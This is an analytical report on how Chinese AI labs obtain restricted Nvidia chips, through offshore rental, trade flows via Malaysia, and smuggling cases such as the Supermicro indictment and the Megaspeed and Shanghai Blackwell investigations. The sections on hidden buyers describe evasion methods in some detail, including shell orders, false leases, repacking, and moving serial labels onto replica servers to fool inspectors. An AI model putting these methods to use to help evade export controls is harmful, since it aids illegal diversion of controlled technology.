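Tencent's contract suggests a rental price of roughly $1.60 per chip per hour, if the $7 billion is spread evenly over 100,000 chips and five years. *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026) puts that at 43% below the standard rate for an H100. At $1.60, a lab could rent 2,000 chips for three months for about $7 million, compared with $140 million to buy 2,000 Blackwells.

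A small lab is unlikely to get that price. Tencent committed to five years and agreed to pay about $2.1 billion upfront, and its chips may be cheaper than Blackwells. But even at three times Tencent's rate, the same three months would cost about $21 million, if an operator would offer such a short lease. A lab that trains all year for several years saves much less by renting.

A lab can rent a dedicated cluster, where it has the same servers to itself for the whole lease, or shared capacity, which the operator divides among customers. With shared capacity, the lab may have to wait or accept fewer GPUs than it wanted. The Tom's Hardware article on Rubin lists limited allocations, queues and little freedom to customize the system among the drawbacks of renting, and argues that rented capacity rarely gives a lab uninterrupted use of a large, uniform cluster. That is a serious problem for training,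 where thousands of GPUs have to work in step for weeks. But the article also says that a developer that can rent enough systems may manage "without much hassle". At least one Chinese customer found enough, since the Norwegian contract covered 2,304 GPUs of one type at one site.

Chinese law also restricts what data a lab can send abroad. Under rules from 2024, a company must pass a government security assessment before it exports "important data", as defined by the authorities, or personal information on more than a million people in a year. Smaller exports of personal information can also require a filing or a certificate. Public web pages, books and computer code, which make up most of the text in a typical training set, are less likely to trigger these requirements than users' conversations or a Chinese bank's customer records. A lab could train the main model in Malaysia and then bring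 it back to China to adapt it with sensitive data. The adapted model could then run on domestic chips, which TechSpot reports Chinese companies increasingly use for their finished models.

### The risk of losing access

A lab that rents chips can lose access to them because of someone else's decision. This risk became more concrete in early November 2026, when Nvidia told its cloud partners to get at least 51% of their business from outside China, according to Downing (2026), *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Udinmwen (2026), *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, quotes one reaction: "It will definitely hurt business."

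BIS's new license requirement for large-scale renting to Chinese companies took effect on 19 November. A week later, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026), companies selling Nvidia chips were telling neoclouds that they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity went to Chinese customers. CNBC reported this, citing two people familiar with the matter. Thousands of B300s, many meant for data centers serving Chinese companies, had gone up for sale, and B300 rental prices had fallen about 7% in a month.

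Existing leases are at risk too. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that operators already serving Chinese customers have 90 days to get a license, and that Nscale will need one to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland. *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (EconoTimes, 2026) values Nscale's agreements with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies at about $3 billion, though these are at different stages.

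A lab that loses access to rented chips partway through training can still keep most of the training it has paid for. During training, the lab regularly saves a copy of the weights and the other information it needs to resume, and it can send these copies to China as it goes. If the operator cut it off two months into a three-month run, the lab could finish on other chips. It would need to find a comparable cluster, and moving to a different type of chip could take weeks of engineering work.

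### Does renting defeat the purpose of the controls?

In defense of renting, an Nvidia spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that "the export rules allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries" by design. Nvidia also argues that these clouds will bring tens of billions of dollars and well-paid jobs to the United States, and that earlier controls handed the Chinese market to foreign competitors. Aolani says it fully complies with the export rules.

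The countries that host the data centers also have money at stake. Garekar (2026) writes in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* that the November rule could end Southeast Asia's data center boom.

Critics respond that a chip's location matters little if a Chinese lab can still use it. The US government acted on a similar concern in 2024, when, according to The Decoder, it forced G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, to sell its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance, to keep its access to Nvidia chips. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department regulate this kind of access. As of November, the Senate had not voted on the bill.

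The US government was divided for most of the year. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a review that BIS's enforcement arm began after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Officials were listing the countries where smugglers obtained chips for China and those where Chinese companies used chips remotely, although remote use was legal. Some in the administration had long wanted to end it. But the Commerce Department had shelved its draft rules, including one to curb sales to Malaysia and Thailand, and it was unclear whether BIS could regulate cloud contracts.

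Much of the disagreement is about what the controls are for. If the aim is to keep China from building up a stock of advanced chips that the United States can't reach, renting serves that aim fairly well. Nobody in China can quietly hand a server in Norway to the army, and the events of November show how quickly Nvidia and the US government can put pressure on its owners, which they can't do with a server in Shenzhen.

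If export controls are meant to keep Chinese labs from training models as good as American ones, renting defeats that aim almost completely while it lasts, because a lab gets the same computing power from rented chips as from smuggled ones. Cutting off the lab's access later can delay its next model, but the lab keeps the weights of any model it has already trained.

Nvidia's economic argument is strongest if Chinese companies can easily switch to another supplier, which they probably can't do for now. The Tom's Hardware article on Rubin reports that China's leading developers increasingly accept that domestic chips are unlikely to catch up soon, which is why they were trying to rent Rubin. Stopping the rentals would therefore probably leave them with less computing power in the short run. Over several years, it could also give Chinese chipmakers more customers and more money to improve,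 as Nvidia warns. But Nvidia is not a neutral judge of that risk, because its September agreement with Aolani includes revenue sharing and credit support, so it may earn money from the rent as well as from the chips.

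## How many Nvidia accelerators did Malaysia import, and where did they go?

Malaysia probably imported a few hundred thousand Nvidia accelerators (AI chips such as the H100 and B200) in 2024 and 2025. Some stayed in Malaysian data centers, where local, Western and Chinese companies use them, and some probably went on to China. The proportions are uncertain, even to the Malaysian government. According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani told parliament on 1 December 2026 that Malaysia had asked the United States for the importers' names because it lacked proper records.

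### The figure of 275,000

Press coverage credited the figure of about 275,000 accelerators to Epoch AI, but it is unclear how Epoch would have derived it. *Diversion and resale* (2026), Epoch's main report on chip smuggling, estimates how many chips smugglers moved into China and gives no total for Malaysia's imports. Epoch's separate analysis of Malaysian trade gives its main results in dollars rather than chip counts. It is safest to treat the 275,000 as a press figure and check it against other data.

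Customs records give a shipment's value, weight and broad category of goods, but they don't normally count GPUs. Anyone estimating the number of chips has to divide the value by an assumed price.

Outlook India's headline mentions a "$12 billion supply network," which could be the same estimate in dollars. Dividing $12 billion by 275,000 chips gives about $44,000 each, a plausible average for a mix of Hopper and Blackwell servers. But other figures are also close to $12 billion, including Taiwan's recorded exports to Malaysia over 16 months, so the plausible price doesn't establish that the headline refers to the 275,000 chips.

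### Taiwan's export records

Taiwanese companies assemble a large share of the world's Nvidia servers, so Taiwan's export records offer a cross-check. In 2025 a user of X, @kakashiii111, compiled the records for "GPU" exports to Malaysia:

| Period | Value |
| --- | --- |
| 2022 | $0.82 billion |
| 2023 | $1.28 billion |
| 2024 | $4.88 billion |
| January and February 2025 | $1.75 billion |
| March 2025 | $1.96 billion |
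| April 2025 | $2.74 billion |

The first two figures come from Nenni's *Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Malaysia Break New Record*, a repost of the original analysis. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) gives the figures for 2024 and April 2025, and Tom's Hardware's *GPU imports to Malaysia surge by 3,400% in 2025* gives the March figure. The figure for January and February is the four-month total of $6.45 billion minus the March and April figures.

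The label "GPU" is probably too narrow. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* explains that Taiwan's public data put everything from cheap laptops to Nvidia's most expensive servers under one customs heading, 8471. The article puts Taiwan's March 2025 exports to Malaysia at $1.87 billion for computer systems and $61 million for computer parts. Their total, $1.93 billion, is almost the same as the $1.96 billion of "GPUs" for that month, so the GPU figures may cover computer equipment in general. TrendForce gives $2.4 billion for computer systems in the same month, so the sources don't agree even on the broad category.

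Still, AI servers probably account for most of the growth. Taiwan's exports in this category averaged about $1 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, then reached $2.74 billion in a single month. Malaysian demand for laptops is unlikely to have grown that much.

Buyers also had a lawful reason to rush to get servers in March and April, because the AI Diffusion Rule's license requirement was due to apply from 15 May 2025.

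Taiwan's exports for 2024 and the first four months of 2025 come to about $11.3 billion. The number of chips this represents depends on the price:

- At $21,000 per chip, it is about 540,000. This is a low price even for Hopper, since Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists the H100 at $25,000 in 2023.
- At $31,000, it is about 360,000. This is the average in Epoch's figures for one alleged smuggling scheme, in which about half the chips were B200s.
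- At $61,000, it is about 185,000. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that a server with eight B200s sold for about $489,000 on the Chinese black market, or roughly $61,000 per chip.

The 275,000 figure falls within this range. It may be too low for the full two years, because the $11.3 billion leaves out the last eight months of 2025 and any servers that reached Malaysia from Singapore or the United States. However, some of the $11.3 billion paid for equipment without Nvidia chips. The Taiwanese data support a total in the hundreds of thousands, but they are too imprecise to separate 275,000 from 200,000 or 400,000.

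### Could all of the chips have stayed in Malaysia?

If Malaysia had imported far more chips than its data centers could run, that would be good evidence that many had left the country. A rough way to check is to compare the electricity the chips would need with the electricity available to the data centers.

An H100 uses up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server and the cooling roughly double that, to about 1.4 kilowatts. On the same basis, a B200 needs about 2 kilowatts. So 275,000 chips would need about 385 megawatts if they were all H100s, or 550 megawatts if they were all B200s.

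Malaysia had about 1,300 megawatts of data center capacity in June 2025, with another 3,000 in development, according to The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem* (2025). Running all 275,000 chips would have used roughly 30 to 40 percent of the existing capacity, which could have powered about 650,000 B200s or 930,000 H100s.

This check is rough, because many of these data centers run ordinary websites and storage, and not every building can cool AI servers. But operators were clearly preparing for many more AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, which tracked the sites one by one, also counted about 3,000 megawatts being built within a few years, and argued that only AI could need so much power in one place. The size of Malaysia's imports alone is therefore not evidence of smuggling.

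### Who uses the chips that stayed?

Some of the demand comes from American companies, including Oracle, that were "massively expanding" their data centers in Malaysia in 2025, according to the Taipei Times (2025). But American companies can rent their chips to Chinese customers, as Oracle has done by leasing about 100,000 chips in Southeast Asia to Tencent. Import records name at most the company that took delivery, so even a complete list of importers would not show who uses the chips.

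*Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that people in the industry think about half of Malaysia's data center capacity, by then 1,400 megawatts, serves the Chinese market. This is the best available estimate of Chinese use, but it covers electrical capacity rather than chips and presumably includes ordinary cloud services as well as AI. It is also hard to check because Malaysian rules don't require data centers to disclose their end users.

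If half of the 275,000 chips served Chinese customers, those customers would have had the use of nearly 140,000. Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented servers to Alibaba, could account for many of these. Epoch AI quotes figures showing that Megaspeed reportedly imported at least 136,000 GPUs by November 2025, and that Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

Some direct evidence also suggests that Chinese companies have trained models in Malaysia. Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew there in March 2025 with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centers. The Malaysian government said it was checking the report. If the engineers were renting the chips, this could have been legal.

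### The gap between Chinese and Malaysian records

When goods cross a border, both countries normally record them. Analysts call the two sets of records mirror trade data because they should roughly match. If China records $100 million of servers imported from Malaysia but Malaysia records only $20 million exported to China, the $80 million difference needs an explanation, though the cause is not necessarily illegal.

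*Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, by Juniewicz for Epoch AI, reports that China recorded about $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is about $3.2 billion.

Smuggling would produce a gap in this direction. Someone sending restricted chips through Malaysia has a reason to hide them from Malaysian customs but much less reason to hide them from Chinese customs, since selling them is legal in China. Exporters do mislabel servers. In 2026 Malaysian customs seized one shipment declared as "computer components" (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026) and another declared as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). If such a shipment got through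 and the Chinese importer declared it correctly, it would appear as servers only in China's records.

Here is what $3.2 billion would buy at the same three prices:

| Price per chip | Type of chip | Number of chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $21,000 | Hopper | 152,000 | 152,000 |
| $31,000 | Half B200, half Hopper | 102,000 | 180,000 |
| $61,000 | B200 at black-market prices | 52,000 | 131,000 |

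The number of chips varies threefold, but the computing power varies much less, because the more expensive chips are also faster. Anyone who claims a number of smuggled chips therefore needs to specify which chips.

The $61,000 price is probably too high here, because buyers paid it inside China. Epoch says resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the server's manufacturer charges. If importers declared prices closer to the manufacturer's, the same gap could represent roughly 80,000 to 105,000 B200s.

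If the whole gap was Nvidia chips from the 275,000, between a fifth and a little over half of Malaysia's imports went on to China, leaving about 120,000 to 220,000 in Malaysia.

### Would smuggling be the only explanation?

The title of Epoch's analysis says "consistent with", and this caution is justified. Several lawful practices could also open a gap.

Chinese and Malaysian figures for trade between the two countries can differ partly because importers and exporters record different things. Chinese import statistics normally give the country where a product was made, while an exporting country records where it believes the product is going. Suppose a factory in Johor builds a server and sells it to a distributor in Singapore, which sells it to a company in Shanghai. China would record an import from Malaysia, but Malaysia would record an export to Singapore. The same mismatch would occur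 if the server went through Hong Kong, which keeps its own customs records.

Malaysia makes enough servers for this to matter. TrendForce (2025) reports that Taiwan's Wiwynn has assembled server racks in Johor since 2023, and that the American company Supermicro began shipping from new capacity there of up to 5,000 racks a month by the end of 2024. At an illustrative $300,000 per rack, about 11,000 racks would fill the whole gap. Supermicro could make that many in a little over two months at full capacity. Most of those racks presumably went to other countries, but only a small share would need to have reached China indirectly.

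This way of recording origin can also hide smuggling. A server built in Taiwan and sent through Malaysia should appear in China's records as Taiwanese, unless the importer declares otherwise. The gap would not include such a server, so it isn't an upper limit on how many chips went through Malaysia to China.

Differences in customs codes could also contribute to the gap. Heading 8471 has many subdivisions, and two countries can classify the same machine differently. If Malaysia files a server under a code that the analysis doesn't count, the server will seem to be missing from its exports. Valuation matters less, because the freight and insurance usually included in import values add only a few percent, and even a smuggler's markup of 100 percent would not explain why China's figure is six times Malaysia's.

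The servers also may not have contained restricted chips. Some would have had only ordinary processors, and others could have had H20s. Epoch says China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the April 2025 license requirement. If less than a fifth of those H20s, by value, reached China through a third country in servers built in Malaysia, they would account for the whole gap.

Documented cases add up to much less than the gap. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, less than half a percent of the gap. This total is weak evidence of the true scale, since smugglers try not to leave records that researchers can find.

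The gap is good evidence that billions of dollars of servers reached China in ways that Malaysia's records don't show, but weaker evidence that those servers contained restricted chips. US prosecutors and journalists have separately described large diversion schemes in Southeast Asia, so smuggling probably explains some of the gap, but the trade data can't show how much.

The smuggled share would not have to be large to matter for the models in DePue's study. If B200s made up a fifth of the gap's value, that would be about 10,000 chips even at black-market prices, more than DePue's best estimates for all five training runs.

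### Did Malaysia's permit rule make a difference?

Until July 2025, Malaysia did not control exports of Nvidia servers under the Strategic Trade Act 2010, its main export control law. A company could therefore send them to China without a Malaysian permit, even if doing so broke US law. In March 2025, according to Fortune (2025), the United States asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Zafrul Aziz, then Malaysia's trade minister, said Washington wanted to be sure that servers did not "suddenly move to another ship". That month Malaysia also said it had found no evidence of the shipments at issue in a Singapore fraud case, in which prosecutors accused three men of lying about where AI servers would end up.

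On 14 July 2025 the trade ministry announced that, effective immediately, high-performance AI chips of US origin would need a permit to leave Malaysia. Space Daily's *Malaysia clamps down on export, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) reports that the rule also covers transshipment and transit, so it applies to chips that only pass through Malaysia. Companies must notify the ministry at least 30 days in advance.

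The rule depends heavily on what exporters choose to report. According to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips*, a company first checks whether its product meets the technical specifications. If the product does, and the shipment might involve a "restricted activity", the company submits an assessment form, and officials decide whether the shipment needs a permit. A smuggler can skip the form and call the servers computer parts. The law firm also notes that the directive covers advanced AI chips from any country, although the ministry's public statement mentioned only American ones.

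Teoh notes that Malaysia still doesn't require a license to import AI chips. Officials therefore have no complete list of the chips that arrived, which makes it hard to notice when some leave. This is why Johari wanted the United States to name the importers.

It is unclear whether the gap in the trade data narrowed after the July 2025 permit rule, because Epoch AI's totals combine 2024 and 2025. Even a clear fall would be hard to attribute to the permits, because the US government said in the same month that it would allow H20 sales to China again. Epoch AI says this seems to have reduced demand for smuggled chips at first. Smugglers could also have moved to other countries, since C4ADS found the same pattern in Vietnam and India.

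The rule gave Malaysian customs a legal basis for stopping shipments, and officers used it in the 2026 seizures. Those seizures show that people were still trying to move AI servers through Malaysia a year later. On 13 November 2026, the trade ministry said it was checking with customs whether any imported chips had left the country and, if so, whether legally. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that there was no indication Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia.

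Two weeks later, a case involving Blackwell hardware became public. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes Chinese financing records that list a GB300 rack in Shanghai as security for a $14 million loan. Another record lists a GB200 server at the same facility and names Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. Gigabyte said it had shipped the equipment to Malaysia under an export license. This may have been a Taiwanese license, since selling to a non-Chinese buyer in Malaysia didn't require a US license. TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026) attributes the same explanation to Gigabyte spokesperson Vincent Liu.

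If the records and Gigabyte's account are both correct, at least some Blackwell equipment went from Malaysia to China. The first GB300 racks reached customers in July 2025, so if the Shanghai rack also came through Malaysia, it almost certainly left the country after the permit rule began. One rack has far too little computing power to train any of the models in DePue's study, but the case suggests that even equipment this bulky can reach China from Malaysia.

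## How do chips enter China when the real buyer is hidden?

Court documents and press investigations describe the same basic method. A company in Southeast Asia orders Nvidia servers in its own name, brokers repack them and send them on, and resellers or the final user receive them in China. In the largest US case, which involves B200s as well as Hopper chips, one participant has pleaded guilty. Most of the other evidence is press reports or charges that no court has ruled on yet.

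### From the order to the data center

The order is placed by a pass-through company, which buys chips in its own name for a user it doesn't disclose. In the known cases, the company is usually in a country such as Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, where a seller could ship Blackwell chips to a non-Chinese customer without a US license. The seller's own compliance staff were therefore the main check before shipment, and they would want to know whether the customer had a real business and somewhere to run the servers.

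Grunewald notes that in most of the alleged smuggling cases, an obscure company ordered much more than its known business could justify, but the seller filled the order anyway. To make such an order look reasonable, the company needs documents such as a lease for data center space and a statement that it will use the servers itself.

Once the servers arrive in a third country, a shipping company repacks them and sends them to China. The stop gives the seller a legal destination. It also splits one sale into two shipments with different exporters, so no single customs record needs to show the servers going from an American manufacturer to China.

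Some of the servers then go to resellers. Lee and Li, in *Nvidia's flagship chips pour into China via gray channels*, summarize a July 2025 Financial Times investigation that found more than $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had entered China in three months. Resellers charged 3 to 3.5 million yuan (about $420,000 to $490,000) for a machine with eight B200s, roughly 50% above the standard price. That markup leaves about $140,000 to $163,000 per machine for the pass-through company, brokers, shipper and reseller to share. For 250 machines, enough for a training run on 2,000 GPUs, the markup totals $35 million to $41 million.

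One distributor, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold several hundred of these machines for nearly $400 million. At the prices above, that sum would buy about 800 to 950 machines, or 6,500 to 7,600 GPUs.

Most resellers seem to be much smaller. Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal investigation from July 2024 that found more than 70 distributors, many with only dozens of chips. A month later, The New York Times found nearly 100 stores claiming to sell restricted chips. One vendor told the paper that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described a single order for 2,000. Both reports came out before Blackwell chips were widely available. A lab training a large model needs a thousand or more matching chips at about the same time, so it would probably have to deal with one of the few large sellers.

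A large buyer can also skip the resellers and set up its own shell company abroad, but Epoch AI estimates that about 82% of smuggled chips (range 57% to 96%) go through resellers and brokers. This estimate is a judgment, based partly on the fact that every known diversion case involved middlemen.

The company that takes delivery in China could be a data center operator that rents the servers to an AI lab. Chinese filings that Moonshot disputes describe such an arrangement. A lab could therefore use smuggled chips without dealing with the smuggler.

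### Why resellers in China can sell the chips openly

The license requirement is a US rule, and China doesn't enforce it. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China. According to Lee and Li, a buyer can import them legally by clearing customs and paying the taxes. An importer who hid the servers from Chinese customs could still be penalized in China for the false declaration or the unpaid tax.

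This helps explain why Chinese vendors could advertise B200s on TikTok and RedNote, a Chinese social media app. The vendors also offered testing and after-sales support, which is valuable because Nvidia won't service the chips.

The legal risk is greatest for people outside China, such as employees of American server makers, who may live where the FBI can arrest them. US prosecutors can charge resellers in Shenzhen but can't have them arrested there.

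The law varies among the countries that chips pass through on their way to China. *Super Micro Insists Cooperation as Taiwan Authorities Storm Offices* (Zafar, 2026) reports that re-exporting chips to China is not itself a crime in Taiwan, which complicated a Taiwanese investigation into breaches of US restrictions. Singapore's case over AI servers is for fraud, not for breaking US export rules. Someone who told every seller and customs officer the truth might break no law in some of these countries, but would be unlikely to get the chips.

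### The Supermicro case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Supermicro, an American company. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro and was a senior vice president there. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

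The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme in which Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They told executives at a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1. A logistics company repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, though nobody involved had a U.S. license to send them there.

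Prosecutors say Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. They specifically allege that at least $510 million worth of these went to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press coverage sometimes confuses the two figures. Prosecutors also allege, in a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, that "most of the servers" Company-1 ordered for the defendants went to China, but they don't give a total. Epoch AI assumes in its estimates that the total was between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion.

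The indictment names the B200, H100 and H200, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that the $510 million shipment included both B200s and H200s. The exact mix is not public, but Epoch AI assumes half the chips were B200s. On that assumption, $2.5 billion would buy about 80,000 GPUs, or 141,000 H100 equivalents.

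With the same mix, $510 million would buy about 16,000 GPUs, including about 8,000 B200s. That is far more than the 1,500 to 2,100 GPUs that DePue's best estimates imply for the two models with a B200 or B300 fingerprint, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3, combined. The other four models' fingerprints match the GB200 or GB300, so B200s could not have produced them. Prosecutors named no Chinese customer when they announced the charges, so the case shows how a lab could have got enough B200s but not that any of the four labs did.

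The timing of the $510 million shipment also makes sense, because the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply from 15 May 2025 and anyone using a pass-through company in Southeast Asia had a reason to ship before then.

Prosecutors have not publicly named Company-1. Grunewald cites a Bloomberg report that OBON, a Bangkok company, received the $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. That estimate is about right, since 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, would use roughly 136 megawatts with cooling. A little-known company would therefore have needed a large share of the country's data center capacity to run the servers.

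According to the summary of the indictment, Supermicro's compliance team put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew, but Liaw and Chang worked to lift the holds. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it seem Company-1 had enough space for the servers.

The defendants also allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's servers where Company-1 claimed to keep the real ones. Some were in a warehouse that Supermicro audited in August 2025. Before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial numbers onto the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. If the allegation is true, an inspector who only counted machines and checked serial numbers could have found nothing wrong after the real servers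 had left for China.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a plea deal. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) lists four counts: conspiracy to violate export controls, conspiracy to smuggle goods, conspiracy to defraud the United States, and obstruction of justice. *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the court will sentence Sun in September 2027.

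Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Patel reports that the court moved Liaw's trial from November 2026 to March 2027, after the defense disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena that might be relevant. Chang has not appeared in court or entered a plea. Prosecutors described Chang as a fugitive when they announced the charges.

Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, said in March that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked" and that the three men had deceived it. Liaw left the board, and the independent directors opened an investigation. In August, Supermicro said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

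As part of Taiwan's own investigation, a court detained two Supermicro employees and an executive of another company, Albatron, in July 2026, according to *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The guilty plea by Sun, who helped run the scheme, is the strongest public evidence that people sent servers to China this way on a large scale. His admission that the scheme existed would stand even if a jury acquitted Liaw. The plea doesn't establish that Liaw or Chang took part, and prosecutors may still have to prove the dollar figures and each person's role at trial.

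### Megaspeed and the 50,000 chips

Megaspeed, the Singaporean company that rented servers to Alibaba, is harder to judge because it had a real business that could explain at least some of its purchases. Alice Huang founded it in 2023. She is the former executive whose relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, caused the scandal of November 2026 (the two are not related). Bloomberg (2026) reports that Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a cloud partner within four days of its creation, and that Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia.

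By November 2025, Megaspeed had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion. Late that year, the US government asked Nvidia to check how many it could find. According to Grunewald, Nvidia found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 missing. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they didn't have Megaspeed's servers.

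Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one". Nvidia has also said its checks found no sign of diversion, according to EconoTimes. The company has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses.

Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling chips. On 13 November, Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reported that the company had announced an audit to account for all of its restricted GPUs. The article also says Malaysia was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had sent imported AI hardware to other countries.

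The 50,000 missing chips could have been in storage, as Nvidia's later statement suggests, or at a site Nvidia had not yet visited. Some might have arrived after Nvidia's visits but before the end of the period the import figure covers. Or someone could have sent them to China. Epoch AI treats the chips as possibly diverted, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

If Nvidia is right that the chips were in warehouses, Megaspeed was leaving a very large amount of new hardware unused. Epoch AI values the 50,000 chips at about $1.7 billion and estimates that 80% were B200s. There could be an ordinary explanation, such as data centers that opened late, but a company that rents out chips loses income every month they sit in storage.

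Nvidia also had reasons to want a reassuring answer. It had sold the chips to a company it had approved, and its chief executive later admitted to an affair with the founder. After authorities in Singapore detained Alice Huang, Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Commerce Department officials investigating Megaspeed to ask what was happening. The Justice Department then took over the investigation. None of this shows that Nvidia's count was wrong, but the dummy servers in the Supermicro case are a reason to want an independent count that checks whether the machines work.

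Grunewald also cites a larger allegation, reported by The Information, a technology news site. Two unnamed people who know Alice Huang told the site that she had helped arrange at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia shipments through Chinese companies, and that these companies moved about 240,000 banned chips into China. It is unclear how many of these chips, if any, Megaspeed had bought. Nobody has published documents confirming the total.

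In late November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and several related companies, including its Malaysian subsidiaries, because of the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorized users. Megaspeed says it did nothing wrong and that Alice Huang left in August 2025, according to the Reuters report *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer* (AsiaOne, 2026). A blacklisting requires much less proof than a criminal conviction, so it shows that officials were worried about Megaspeed but not that they could prove smuggling.

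The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases probably involve different chips. Epoch AI concludes that Megaspeed and Company-1 from the Supermicro case appear to be separate companies, because Megaspeed reportedly bought from the server maker Aivres and directly from Nvidia.

### Blackwell servers in a Shanghai data center

The best public evidence of Blackwell hardware inside China comes from the Shanghai loan records. On 27 November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had put Blackwell chips in the Yangtze River Delta Project, a Shanghai data center with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. The Business Times carried the story as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026).

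One of the companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged the GB300 rack as collateral for its $14 million loan from Shanghai Innovation Bank, and the filings include the rack's serial number. The other company, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the same data center when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a finance-leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency.

The borrowers evidently weren't worried about telling Chinese lenders that they had restricted servers. This fits Chinese law, which allows such servers to be used as ordinary collateral.

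Gigabyte traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to its Malaysian customer in late 2025. It said the servers should not have ended up in Shanghai and that it didn't know how they got there. Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026) reports that Gigabyte described the rack as a sample.

Gigabyte would not name the customer or say whether it had ever sold to Megaspeed. Shipping records reviewed by Reuters show that between 2024 and 2026, Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware from several suppliers, including a Gigabyte unit. But those imports went to Indonesia, so the records don't show that Megaspeed was the Malaysian customer.

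Gigabyte said it makes customers promise in writing not to divert servers and tells them not to rent computing power to Chinese-backed companies. It said it would stop supplying the Malaysian customer if that customer had broken their agreement, but believed it had sent the customer a few more shipments after the Shanghai equipment. As of 30 November, neither US nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted Gigabyte.

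Shuoyao told Bloomberg that its ties to Megaspeed were "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation", according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026).

A Hopper chip found in China may have been bought before US export rules changed. Reuters found in April 2024 that Chinese organizations had obtained restricted chips in servers made by Gigabyte, Dell and Supermicro, but couldn't tell whether the resellers had bought them before the change. Blackwell chips have required a license for China from the start, so if a rack of them is in Shanghai, someone almost certainly broke US export rules to get it there.

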